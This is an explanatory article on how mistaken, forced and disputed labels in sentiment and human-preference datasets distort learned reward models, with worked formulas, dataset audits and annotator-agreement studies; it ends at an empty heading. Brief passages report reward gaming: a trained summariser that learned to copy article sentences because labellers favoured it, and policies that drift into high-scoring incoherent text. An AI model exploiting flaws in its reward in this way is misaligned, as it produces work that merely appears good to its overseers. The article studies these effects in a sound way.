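# How label noise in sentiment and preference data distorts learned reward models

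## How labelled text becomes a reward

A reward model is a neural network that gives a text a score meant to reflect how much people would prefer it. Developers use these scores to steer language models, which are programs that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the aim is usually a more helpful or more accurate assistant. In controlled text generation, the aim is text with a chosen property, such as positive sentiment, which is a standard test case. Nobody can write a formula for "helpful" or "cheerful", so the network learns to score from texts people have labelled.

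Some labels are mistakes, and others come from forms that offered only two answers when neither fitted. Label noise includes both, since it is any difference between the recorded label and the one a careful judge would give. Its effect depends on how a label is turned into a number and how that number then changes the text the model produces.

### Scoring single texts

Suppose each training text is labelled positive or negative. A classifier computes a raw score s for the text and converts it into a probability of being positive, p = σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where σ is the logistic function. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a text labelled positive and −log(1 − p) for one labelled negative. After training, the developer can use s itself as the reward. It equals log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that the text is positive. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built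 a sentiment reward for the language model GPT-2 this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a small network trained on Amazon reviews sorted into two classes.

If the classifier gives "The soup was wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, the reward is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, with natural logarithms here and throughout. If the training label is "positive", the loss is −log 0.95 = 0.05. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward has size 1 − p = 0.05, so the next training step barely raises the reward. "The soup came with bread", at a probability of 0.5, gets a reward of 0, and "The soup was cold", at 0.05, gets −2.94.

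A log-odds reward has no upper limit, so a small increase in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the reward from 4.6 to 6.9. That gain is as large as the one from turning a neutral sentence into one that the classifier rates 0.91 positive. Some designs avoid this by keeping the reward within a fixed range. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) trained a small GPT-2 on millions of product and film reviews to predict a value between 0 and 1, using squared error instead of cross-entropy. Their loss gives more weight to later tokens, but it covers every prefix of a text as well as the whole, so the model can score a sentence that is still being written.

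### Scoring by comparison

Asking people for absolute scores works badly. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that labellers could not give consistent fine-grained numbers, and had them pick the best of four texts instead. Labellers now usually see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, often on a graded scale. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale from an early project that has no midpoint, so labellers cannot record a tie. The project then reduced the graded answers to binary ones before training. Lambert also points out that the preferred response is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

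To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j is i's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e^r, with r the reward, gives

P(winner preferred to loser) = σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. Training looks for rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

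loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

For example, a labeller might compare two answers to a request to describe a hotel and prefer "Bright room, kind staff, and we slept well" to "The room had a bed and a window". If the reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.2, the margin is 1.0, the model's probability for the recorded choice is σ(1.0) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the margin would be −1.0 and the loss 1.31. At a margin of 3.0, the loss is only 0.05, and further training on the pair changes the model little.

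Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject that this loss is again binary cross-entropy. The margin is the log-odds of the preference, just as the raw score was the log-odds of a positive label for a single text. A classifier's reward is zero where positive and negative are equally likely, but a pairwise reward has no fixed zero, because adding 5 to the scores of both hotel descriptions changes neither the margin nor the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The pairwise model therefore only ranks a neutral text against its alternatives, without the natural score a classifier would give it.

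According to Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, most preference tuning still uses Bradley–Terry reward models. For reasoning tasks, some developers go back to labelling single texts, marking each solution correct or incorrect.

### Putting the reward to work

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n texts from the language model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert's lecture, four completions score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first is kept. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every reward would not change the choice. A developer can also fine-tune the language model on the texts kept this way, a procedure known as rejection sampling.

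Reinforcement learning changes the model directly. The generator under training, called the policy and written π, produces texts, receives rewards and shifts its probabilities towards whatever scored well. Left alone it would drift into incoherent text that happens to score highly, so Ziegler and colleagues subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model ρ. For a prompt x and a text y the quantity to maximise becomes

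r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty, and β sets its strength. If the policy has made a text four times as likely as it was originally, then with β = 0.5 the penalty subtracts 0.5 × log 4 = 0.69 from that text's reward. The penalty keeps the writing coherent and varied, and keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score. The RLHF Book reports that many developers of reasoning models have since switched it off.

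With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has a closed form:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The new probability of each text is its probability under the original model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A text with zero probability under the original model stays at zero whatever its reward.

A small case shows the tilt. Let the original model continue "The hotel room was" in just three ways.

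| Continuation | Original probability | Reward | Optimal policy, β = 2 | Optimal policy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "on the third floor" | 60% | 0 | 28% | 7% |
| "clean and bright" | 30% | 2 | 38% | 27% |
| "absolutely perfect" | 10% | 4 | 34% | 66% |

Halving β raises the most gushing continuation from about a third of the output to two thirds. In general, the odds between two texts change by a factor of exp(difference in reward/β), so any error in the reward is also divided by β and exponentiated. Ziegler and colleagues scaled rewards to a variance of 1 and set β to 0.1 when they trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles. Under the formula, overrating a summary by one standard deviation would multiply its odds against an accurately scored one by e^10, or about 22,000. Actual training may not reach the optimum the formula describes. In their sentiment experiments, the policy was still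 well short of it after two million sample texts, though longer training closed most of the gap.

With a log-odds reward and β = 1, the formula multiplies each text's probability under the original model by p/(1 − p). Conditioning the original model on the text being positive would, by Bayes' rule, multiply that probability by p alone. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore makes little difference under Bayes' rule, but it increases the log-odds multiplier about tenfold.

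The reward can also steer decoding, the choice of each next token, without retraining the language model. At every step, Deng and Raffel take the k most probable next tokens, score the text with each one appended, and multiply each token's probability by e raised to β times its score. This is the same exponential tilt applied token by token, but unlike the earlier β, a larger value here means stronger steering. With β = 10, if "fine" and "wonderful" are equally likely and lead to scores of 0.5 and 0.9, "wonderful" becomes about 55 times as likely as "fine".

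Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO solves the optimal-policy formula for the reward, which gives β log(π/ρ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the Bradley–Terry loss can train the policy directly. A wrong comparison then affects the policy without first passing through a reward model. Much of the research on noisy preferences uses DPO for its experiments.

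### Wrong labels and forced labels

A mislabelled example has a clear correct label, but somebody recorded the wrong one, such as "negative" for "The food was superb and we will be back". An ambiguous example is one on which careful judges disagree or would choose neither label. "The plot is exactly what you would expect from this director" may be praise or a complaint. "The film runs for ninety minutes" is neutral, but annotators who can only choose between positive and negative will still give it one of those labels.

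*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) turned the distinction between labelling errors and legitimate variation into a procedure, though for a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason. The remaining labels counted as legitimate variation, even when they contradicted each other. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) applies the distinction to preference data and argues that legitimate disagreement should stay in the dataset because it reflects real differences in what people value.

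Reward-model training sets seldom include reasons for their labels, and often have only one label per item. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculated how hard it is to tell whether a pair's only label was reversed. If reversal is as likely as not beforehand, the best guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), even for someone who knows the pair's true reward margin d. That is 27% at a margin of 1 and 2% at a margin of 4. Some error is unavoidable because the Bradley–Terry model expects honest judges to pick the lower-scoring text some of the time, and often when the two scores are close.

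Theorists describe label noise by the noise rate ε, the probability that a label flips. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) classifies noise by what ε depends on.

| Noise type | The chance of a flip depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | nothing; every text runs the same risk | "The battery lasts all day" becomes negative through a slip of the mouse that could have hit any text. |
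| Class-conditional | the true class | "The battery died within an hour" becomes positive because the form has "positive" ticked in advance, an accident that only befalls negative texts. |
| Instance-dependent | the individual text | "Great, another update that deletes my photos" becomes positive because a hurried labeller misses the sarcasm. |

Symmetric and class-conditional noise are popular largely because they are convenient. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) notes that they let an experimenter control exactly how much noise is added. In preference data, the "class" is little more than the preferred response's position on the screen. A labeller who favours the left-hand response produces class-conditional noise, but this noise looks symmetric if the interface shuffles the order and keeps no record of it.

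Instance-dependent noise is the more believable account of human error. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) call it ungrounded to assume that the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the content. They give each pair its own error rate ε. If careful judges would prefer a response with probability p, the recorded label favours it with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). For the hotel pair above, with p = 0.73 and ε = 0.2, a 73–27 split among judges becomes 64–36 in the data. In their model, ε depends on the length of the responses, the predictability of their wording and the gap between their rewards. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a simpler simulation for labels that mark which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference. The closer the two are in strength, the more often the label flips.

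This notation can describe a true toss-up either as equal rewards (p = 0.5) or as a coin-flip label (ε = 0.5). In both cases the recorded label favours each side half the time, so we cannot tell the two apart from a single label.

### Accurate labels of the wrong thing, and unfamiliar text

A learned reward can diverge from human preference even when every label is correct. For example, a five-star review might read, in full, "Fits the old bracket. Does the job." The label "positive" accurately records that the buyer was satisfied, but it is useless as a measure of tone because the wording is flat. Careful relabelling would not help unless the question changed, because a careful judge asked how many stars the buyer gave would also answer five.

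Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy using the log-odds of their Amazon review classifier as the reward, and another on 5,000 human choices of the most "positive and happy" continuation of a passage from a novel. Labellers preferred the second policy's writing in 77% of contexts. This suggests that satisfaction with a product is a poor measure of how happy prose is, but the result doesn't isolate that cause, because the classifier had also learned from reviews and was scoring fiction, and its labels may have contained errors.

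Human comparisons can also measure the wrong thing. In the same study's summarisation task, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 84% of news articles. The model had learned to copy, and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries came straight from the article. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and copied sentences are nearly always accurate. The researchers also suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Choosing a copied summary was not an error for a labeller who carefully followed these incomplete instructions. It was label noise when a labeller used the shortcut and overlooked a better summary, but the dataset records both choices in the same way.

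The remaining cause is text unlike the training data, which the policy moves towards during optimisation. The reward model can score such text wrongly even if its labels are clean and its question well chosen. Ziegler and colleagues tested for this by collecting new labels on the policy's own output during training. For summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained only on labels for the original model's output. For sentiment, the new labels made no difference, and the two policies split the comparisons 50–50. A KL limit had restricted how far the sentiment policy could move from the original model, and within that limit a reward learned from the original model's text was still reliable.

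## Wrong and forced labels in sentiment datasets

Developers who want a sentiment reward rarely collect their own labels and instead train on public datasets. Four English ones recur in the research: IMDb, Amazon Polarity, Yelp Polarity and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The labels in the first three come from the scores reviewers gave, rather than from annotators who read the texts. The makers of these datasets decided which scores to call positive, which to call negative, and what to do with those in the middle.

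### From ratings to two classes

Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDb after the website its reviews come from, contains 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. Users of the site score films out of 10. According to *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020), the dataset labels reviews with scores of 1 to 4 as negative and those with scores of 7 to 10 as positive. Reviews with a 5 or a 6 are in neither class.

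Amazon Polarity comes from a collection of 34.7 million product reviews. In *Text Understanding from Scratch*, Zhang and LeCun (2015) labeled reviews with one or two stars negative and those with four or five stars positive. They left out three-star reviews, about 8% of the collection, because some were "not obviously negative or positive". They cited earlier studies in which people agreed on the polarity of random text only 60–80% of the time. They also considered a neutral class, but keeping three classes the same size would have left fewer reviews in each. The dataset has 2 million reviews per class, and nearly two thirds of all its reviews have one or five stars.

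Yelp Polarity is more confusing. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, say it counts one- and two-star reviews as negative "and 3 and 4 positive". Read literally, this makes three-star reviews positive and gives five-star reviews no label. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentiment Classification on Business Reviews* (2017) follows that reading and reports that five-star reviews were dropped. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue repeats the original wording.

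The wording is almost certainly a slip. In *Fix definition of positive/negative*, Davidg707, a user of the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, matched texts in the Yelp Polarity test set with a companion dataset that keeps all five ratings. The matched negatives all had one or two stars, the matched positives all had four or five, and no three-star review turned up. The companion files number the ratings from zero, so four and five stars appear as 3 and 4, which may have caused the error.

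The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Readers rated each sentence, and every phrase inside it, on a five-point scale. The two-class version, SST-2, merges the two lowest ratings into one class and the two highest into another, and omits the middle rating. For the development set, which researchers use for tuning, Potts and colleagues list 428 negative and 444 positive sentences alongside the neutral ones. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) lists the same 428 and 444 for the two-class version, with no neutral sentences. Omitting the middle rating removes about a fifth of the sentences, but it would remove half of the phrases in the training data, since many phrases carry no opinion.

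| Dataset | Source of the rating | Negative | Positive | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | the reviewer, out of 10 | 1–4 | 7–10 | 5–6 |
| Amazon Polarity | the reviewer, out of 5 | 1–2 | 4–5 | 3 |
| Yelp Polarity | the reviewer, out of 5 | 1–2 | 4–5 | 3 |
| SST-2 | readers, on five points | lowest two | highest two | middle |

### Neutral text with a label, and neutral text left out

None of the four datasets labels text with middling ratings as positive or negative. This doesn't reliably keep neutral text out, because a middling rating often doesn't mean the text is neutral. Potts and colleagues had five crowd workers relabel every sentence in the SST development set. The workers could choose positive, negative, no sentiment or mixed sentiment, and a label needed three of the five votes.

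| Workers' majority | Negative in SST | Positive in SST | Middle rating in SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 359 | 5 | 57 |
| Positive | 2 | 367 | 64 |
| No sentiment | 8 | 23 | 44 |
| Mixed | 35 | 34 | 39 |
| No majority | 24 | 15 | 25 |

More than half of the sentences with a middle rating turned out to be clearly positive or negative. For instance, all five workers called "Barely gets off the ground" negative. Of the 75 sentences that workers judged to have no sentiment, 31 had a positive or negative label in SST. Omitting the middle rating therefore discards many positive and negative sentences and still leaves about 40% of the neutral sentences in the data with a forced label.

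Of the 872 sentences that SST labels positive or negative, workers gave only seven the opposite label, and none of the seven votes was unanimous. "Hilariously inept and ridiculous", which SST counts as positive, got four votes for negative and one for mixed. Far more sentences, 139, came out as neutral, mixed or undecided.

Star ratings may show a similar pattern. *Fault of Our Stars* (Abaiyan, Sutharsan et al., 2026) compared ratings with text in 16,156 reviews of tourist attractions in Sri Lanka. It grouped the stars into negative, neutral and positive, and used a classifier trained on tweets to judge the text. The two disagreed for 3,005 reviews (18.6%). More than half of those had three stars, so a two-class dataset would have dropped them. About three quarters of the rest had neutral text with a positive or negative rating, and only a quarter had text and ratings with opposite sentiments.

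However, the classifier was right on only 83% of a hand-labelled test set, so its own mistakes could account for much of the 18.6%. The disagreement rate ranged from 12.8% for national parks to 26.3% for museums. If those differences come from the reviews and not the classifier's weaknesses, noise from star ratings is instance-dependent.

A rating also applies to a whole review, but many of its sentences express no sentiment. Four of five workers saw none in the Yelp sentence "I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later." Workers found no sentiment in 48% of the 94,459 Yelp sentences in the first round of DynaSent's training data. Potts and colleagues deliberately drew half of those sentences from cases where a model's prediction conflicted with the star rating, so the figure is not an estimate for Yelp in general. This mismatch matters for a reward model trained to score unfinished text, such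 as Deng and Raffel's, because a neutral opening sentence gets the same label as the complaint that follows.

Forcing a label on neutral text affects the reward differently from leaving the text out. If many neutral reviews share the same flat wording and half of them carry each label, the cross-entropy loss is lowest at a probability of 0.5, which gives the correct reward of 0. If 23 out of every 31 are labelled positive, as in the relabelled SST sentences, the loss is lowest at 0.74 and the reward is 1.06. Thirty-one sentences are too few to establish that forced labels skew positive, but any imbalance in them would move the reward away from 0 in the same way.

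If a dataset contains no neutral text, training doesn't move the scores of neutral text towards any particular value. The model extrapolates from whatever the text has in common with positive and negative examples, so an incidental detail such as the name of a country can decide the score. Correcting every label in the dataset would not help, because the neutral examples would still be missing.

Researchers can add a neutral class, but middling ratings are a poor source of labels for it. Potts and colleagues trained a classifier, RoBERTa, on five review datasets, treating three-star reviews and middle SST ratings as neutral. They scored it on each class with F1, which combines the share of the class's texts the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right. On the SST, Yelp and Amazon test sets, it scored between 84 and 91 out of 100 for positive and negative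 text but only 44, 59 and 54 for neutral text. The researchers attribute the low neutral scores to the labels, since a middling rating can mean no opinion, a mixed one, or a reader's uncertainty about what the author meant.

In response, they built DynaSent, a dataset of 121,634 sentences, each judged by five workers, that separates "no sentiment" from "mixed". A second model, also trained on DynaSent's first round, scored 84 on that round's neutral test sentences, slightly better than on the positive and negative ones. It still scored only 45 to 57 on the neutral classes of the older datasets. Part of that gap arises because the DynaSent test set keeps only sentences on which at least four of the five workers agreed.

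*Hybrid TF–IDF Logistic Regression and MLP Neural Baseline* (2026) reports the same problem in Indonesian social media posts. Most of the models' remaining errors were in the neutral class, which was derived from finer emotion labels and could include curiosity, mild surprise and mixed feelings. The models also had few neutral examples to train on.

### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) published the best-known error counts for sentiment data in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Rereading every review by hand would have been too expensive, so they used a classifier to flag suspicious labels and paid people to check those.

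The first stage is called confident learning. A classifier predicts each review's label after training on other reviews, so it cannot have memorised the answer. For each class, the researchers average the classifier's predicted probability of that class across all the reviews labelled with it. If the average for "negative" is 0.85, a review labelled positive counts as a likely error when the classifier gives it at least a 0.85 probability of being negative. The method uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flags that many reviews, starting with those whose labels the classifier contradicts most strongly. The estimate assumes class-conditional noise.

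In the second stage, five crowd workers looked at each flagged review. They saw the recorded label and the classifier's alternative in random order and could choose either, both or neither. The recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. It had an agreed correction if at least three chose the alternative.

| | IMDb test set | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 25,000 | 9,996,437 |
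| Flagged by the classifier | 1,310 | 533,249 |
| Checked by workers | 1,310 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 725 | 732 |
| Errors with an agreed correction | 173 | 302 |
| Errors without one | 552 | 430 |
| Estimated error rate | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The Amazon rate is extrapolated from the 1,000 checks. It also covers a different set of reviews than Amazon Polarity does, because the researchers removed two-star and four-star reviews, which they considered too easy to confuse with one-star and five-star reviews.

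Workers agreed on a correction for only 173 of IMDb's 725 errors. For other datasets, the researchers report separately how often a majority answered "both" or "neither", but their table has unexplained dashes in those columns for IMDb and Amazon. Under the voting rule, each of the other 552 IMDb reviews had at most two votes for the recorded label and at most two for the alternative. If all five workers answered, at least one must have chosen "both" or "neither", and most workers may have done so for some of these reviews.

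The suspect labels in the IMDb test set look more like ambiguity than slips. If a reviewer loves a film but accidentally clicks 1 instead of 10, the text is still positive, and five readers should have little trouble agreeing on the correction. Workers agreed on a correction for 0.7% of the test set. For another 2.2%, most workers rejected the given label but did not agree on the opposite one. Confident learning should, if anything, find slips more readily than ambiguous reviews, because it flags labels that conflict with the classifier's confident predictions. IMDb's makers had also removed reviews with middling scores beforehand, which should have reduced the number of ambiguous reviews.

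Careless checking could also split the votes. The researchers set workers' pay by assuming that each check takes about five seconds, which is enough time for a picture but hardly enough for a film review. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they compared the workers with experts who took 13 times as long. Workers agreed on the classifier's alternative for 25% of flagged images and experts for 18%, because experts more often decided that both labels applied or neither did. If the same is true of film reviews, some of the 173 agreed corrections are doubtful too.

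Both error rates are probably too low, since nobody checked the reviews that the classifier had not flagged. When experts checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimated error rate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%.

Consistent errors are especially likely to go undetected. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labels for scanned documents, found that confident learning fails when unclear category boundaries push the errors in the same direction throughout a dataset. The classifier learns to reproduce the errors with high confidence. If flat but satisfied reviews nearly always have four or five stars, a classifier trained on those stars will predict that such reviews are positive, so confident learning won't flag their labels.

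### Larger models and repeated errors

Models can learn labeling errors that follow a pattern, but random errors are hard to learn because nothing in the text predicts them. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduce patterned errors more often. They tested 34 image classifiers on the 1,428 ImageNet pictures whose labels workers had agreed to correct. NASNet-large, one of the biggest, matched the original wrong labels most often, 20% of the time, and ranked 29th on the corrected labels, with 66% accuracy. The much smaller ResNet-18 matched the wrong labels least often, 7% of the time, and ranked first on the corrected labels, with 82% accuracy.

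Correcting the labels hardly changed the models' ranking on the full test set, where mislabelled pictures are a small minority. To imitate a noisier dataset, the researchers removed correctly labelled pictures at random. Once mislabelled pictures made up about 9% of the remaining set, ResNet-18 was more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, although ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels.

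The cause is uncertain. Large models may fit the errors in their training data more closely, or their designers may have tuned them on a benchmark that contained the same errors. The comparison also favours models that make predictions similar to those of a ResNet-50, which chose the suspicious pictures and proposed the corrections. A second image dataset gave the same result, but with only 18 pictures. Northcutt and colleagues did not repeat the test on text, so it is a guess that a larger sentiment model would reproduce the patterns in star ratings more closely than a small one.

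### Audits since 2025

Recent audits have reported much higher error rates, partly because some of them define a correct label differently. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, re-examined 120 tweets from a 2016 dataset of opinions on given topics, whose makers had discarded the neutral class. The researchers added two more tweets by the same author to each, judged the author's attitude from all three, and changed 28 labels, or 23.3%.

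One of the 28 was the headline of a news explainer about the fuss over Amazon's Prime Day sale. It was first labeled "negative", then relabeled "positive" because of the account's other tweets. The headline alone arguably expresses neither. The language model GPT-4o matched the new labels 89% of the time when it saw all three tweets and 74% when it saw only the original, so some of the information behind the corrections was not in the original tweet. For a reward meant to judge the tone of a text, a label that misses the author's private opinion is not necessarily wrong.

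A high error rate is easier to interpret when a task has definite right answers. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) covers two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. Human checkers found annotation errors in about 42% of the items they examined in each dataset. Correcting these errors raised the measured accuracy of language models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

Language models now do some of the label auditing. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) describes a test for subjective labels such as emotions. The model is given a text and its existing label among the worked examples in the prompt, then has to label the same text. Since the model could easily copy the existing label, that label becomes suspect if the model gives a different one. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 240 items from three emotion datasets, and the review led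 to changes in 62 training items. The researchers had picked three quarters of the reviewed items because they already looked suspicious, so the result doesn't give an error rate for the datasets.

When people approve labels suggested by a language model, their approval is not an independent check on those labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), GPT-4 reached an average F1 of only 0.47 on a subjective labelling task against labels from people working without its help. Scores were significantly higher against labels from people who had reviewed a model's suggestions, which suggests the reviewers had moved towards the model's answers.

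## Errors and real disagreement in preference comparisons

The sentiment of a single review is usually fairly clear, but a preference label depends on how two texts compare. The two are often very similar because developers tend to generate both with the same language model or closely related ones. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found that paired responses were much more similar in meaning in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, than in UltraFeedback, which takes its responses from 17 different models. They also cite earlier evidence that annotators agree less when the responses are closer in quality.

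Annotators also have to weigh qualities against each other. One answer may be more accurate and the other clearer or safer, but the label only records which one the annotator preferred. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared people's overall scores with the errors they had marked in each response. Refusing the request lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much less effect. Annotators may also be judging different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

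A form without a tie option hides how often people have no clear preference. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave the same answer 44% of the time but chose opposite sides only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Without the tie option, many of those ties would have become arbitrary votes.

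Repeated labels could reveal such pairs, but many datasets have only one annotator per pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) wanted to compare groups of annotators on four datasets but had to drop two. PRISM had assigned one participant to each conversation, and HelpSteer2 came with average scores and no record of who gave them. HelpSteer2's creator, NVIDIA, has since released the individual annotations.

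### Agreement rates and noise estimates

Published agreement rates vary widely. In the table below, the rates for summarisation and for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, come from Shen and colleagues. The UltraFeedback range comes from *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), the HH-RLHF figures from Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), and the MultiPref figure from Jha.

| Dataset | What was compared | Agreement |
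|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | people's judgements with the collected preferences | 76% |
| InstructGPT | annotators with each other | 73% |
| UltraFeedback | human agreement reported by its makers | 59–68% |
| HH-RLHF | researchers with annotators | 63% |
| HH-RLHF, a selection of short pairs | new participants with the existing labels | 56.1% |
| MultiPref | two experts on the same pair | 49.9% |

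MultiPref annotators could call a tie, so guessing would produce less than 50% agreement there. With two options, guessing would produce 50%.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether annotators are making errors or have different tastes. Suppose every pair of responses has a right answer and two annotators each miss it with probability ε, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)² + ε². An agreement rate of 73% then implies that each annotator is wrong 16% of the time, and a rate of 63% implies 24%. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people prefer one response in each pair and 16% prefer the other. Two people picked at random would again agree 73% of the time.

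In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated noise ratios using the software package Cleanlab, which implements confident learning, the method Northcutt and colleagues applied to IMDb. They divided the number of samples Cleanlab flagged by the total number of samples.

| Dataset | Labels from | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
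|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The figure for HH-RLHF almost certainly overstates the share of wrong labels. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so Cleanlab seems to have assessed each response separately, with "chosen" or "rejected" as its label. But when an annotator compares two excellent recipes for lentil soup, one must be labeled "rejected". A classifier given only that recipe may confidently predict "chosen", and Cleanlab will then flag a correct label. SHP, which consists of paired responses from Reddit, has the same problem. The three datasets with low estimates avoid it because they score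 each response individually.

Confident learning also flags many labels as errors when labels are hard to predict, because its thresholds are the classifier's average probabilities for each label. If the classifier does little better than guessing, both averages are close to 0.5, and nearly every label that differs from its prediction counts as an error. Confident learning can also flag differences in taste. If 70% of annotators prefer answers with bullet points, the classifier may learn that preference, and the choices of the other 30% may then count as errors.

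A low estimate doesn't prove that the labels are good, either. The 6.09% estimate for UltraFeedback means that a classifier can usually predict GPT-4's scores, which it could do even if GPT-4 made the same mistake every time.

Shen and colleagues have separate evidence that HH-RLHF is noisy. When they flipped some of the training labels, reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence faster than those trained on most of the other datasets, and the researchers suspect that its labels were already noisier. This result supports the ranking in the table better than it supports the 39% figure.

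### Swapped choices and repeated questions

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their answer. He recruited 50 people online and showed each 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, he showed them the selected response on a new page and asked why they had chosen it. On four of the 20 trials, he secretly showed the other response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The page did not show both responses side by side or indicate whether the displayed one had been A or B.

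Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of their four. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant then praised the rival answer that was swapped in, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

Wu used language models to classify the written reasons, then checked the results by hand.

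| What the reason referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant noticed the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Content of the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Content of the response shown after the swap | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

The experiment shows that annotators often miss a wrongly recorded choice, even when they have to defend it. If a labelling website mixed up the two responses in its database, annotators' complaints would not reliably reveal the error. Some people also notice a swap without reporting it, as nine participants who had not objected to any of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

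The 91% result is much weaker evidence that preferences are unstable, because nobody judged the same pair twice. Participants may have missed a swap because they had forgotten the exact wording, trusted the website, or found both answers acceptable. In about a third of the swaps, the reason they gave still matched their original choice, which suggests that the preference had not changed. Only 21% of the reasons clearly supported the substitute. The 91% is also not an error rate for labels, because ordinary annotation records the choice before any such swap could take place.

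The participants' original choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. This is a reason not to rely on one person's label, but the participants and the original annotators were different people and may have had stable preferences that differed.

Asking the same people again is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared personalised responses and repeated some of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The formula above gives the same rate for people with fixed preferences who record the wrong one 20% of the time. Stable differences in taste cannot explain the reversals, because a person with stable taste would choose the same response twice. Agreement was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it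 had been slight, but the sample is so small that this gap could be due to chance.

### Labels from AI judges

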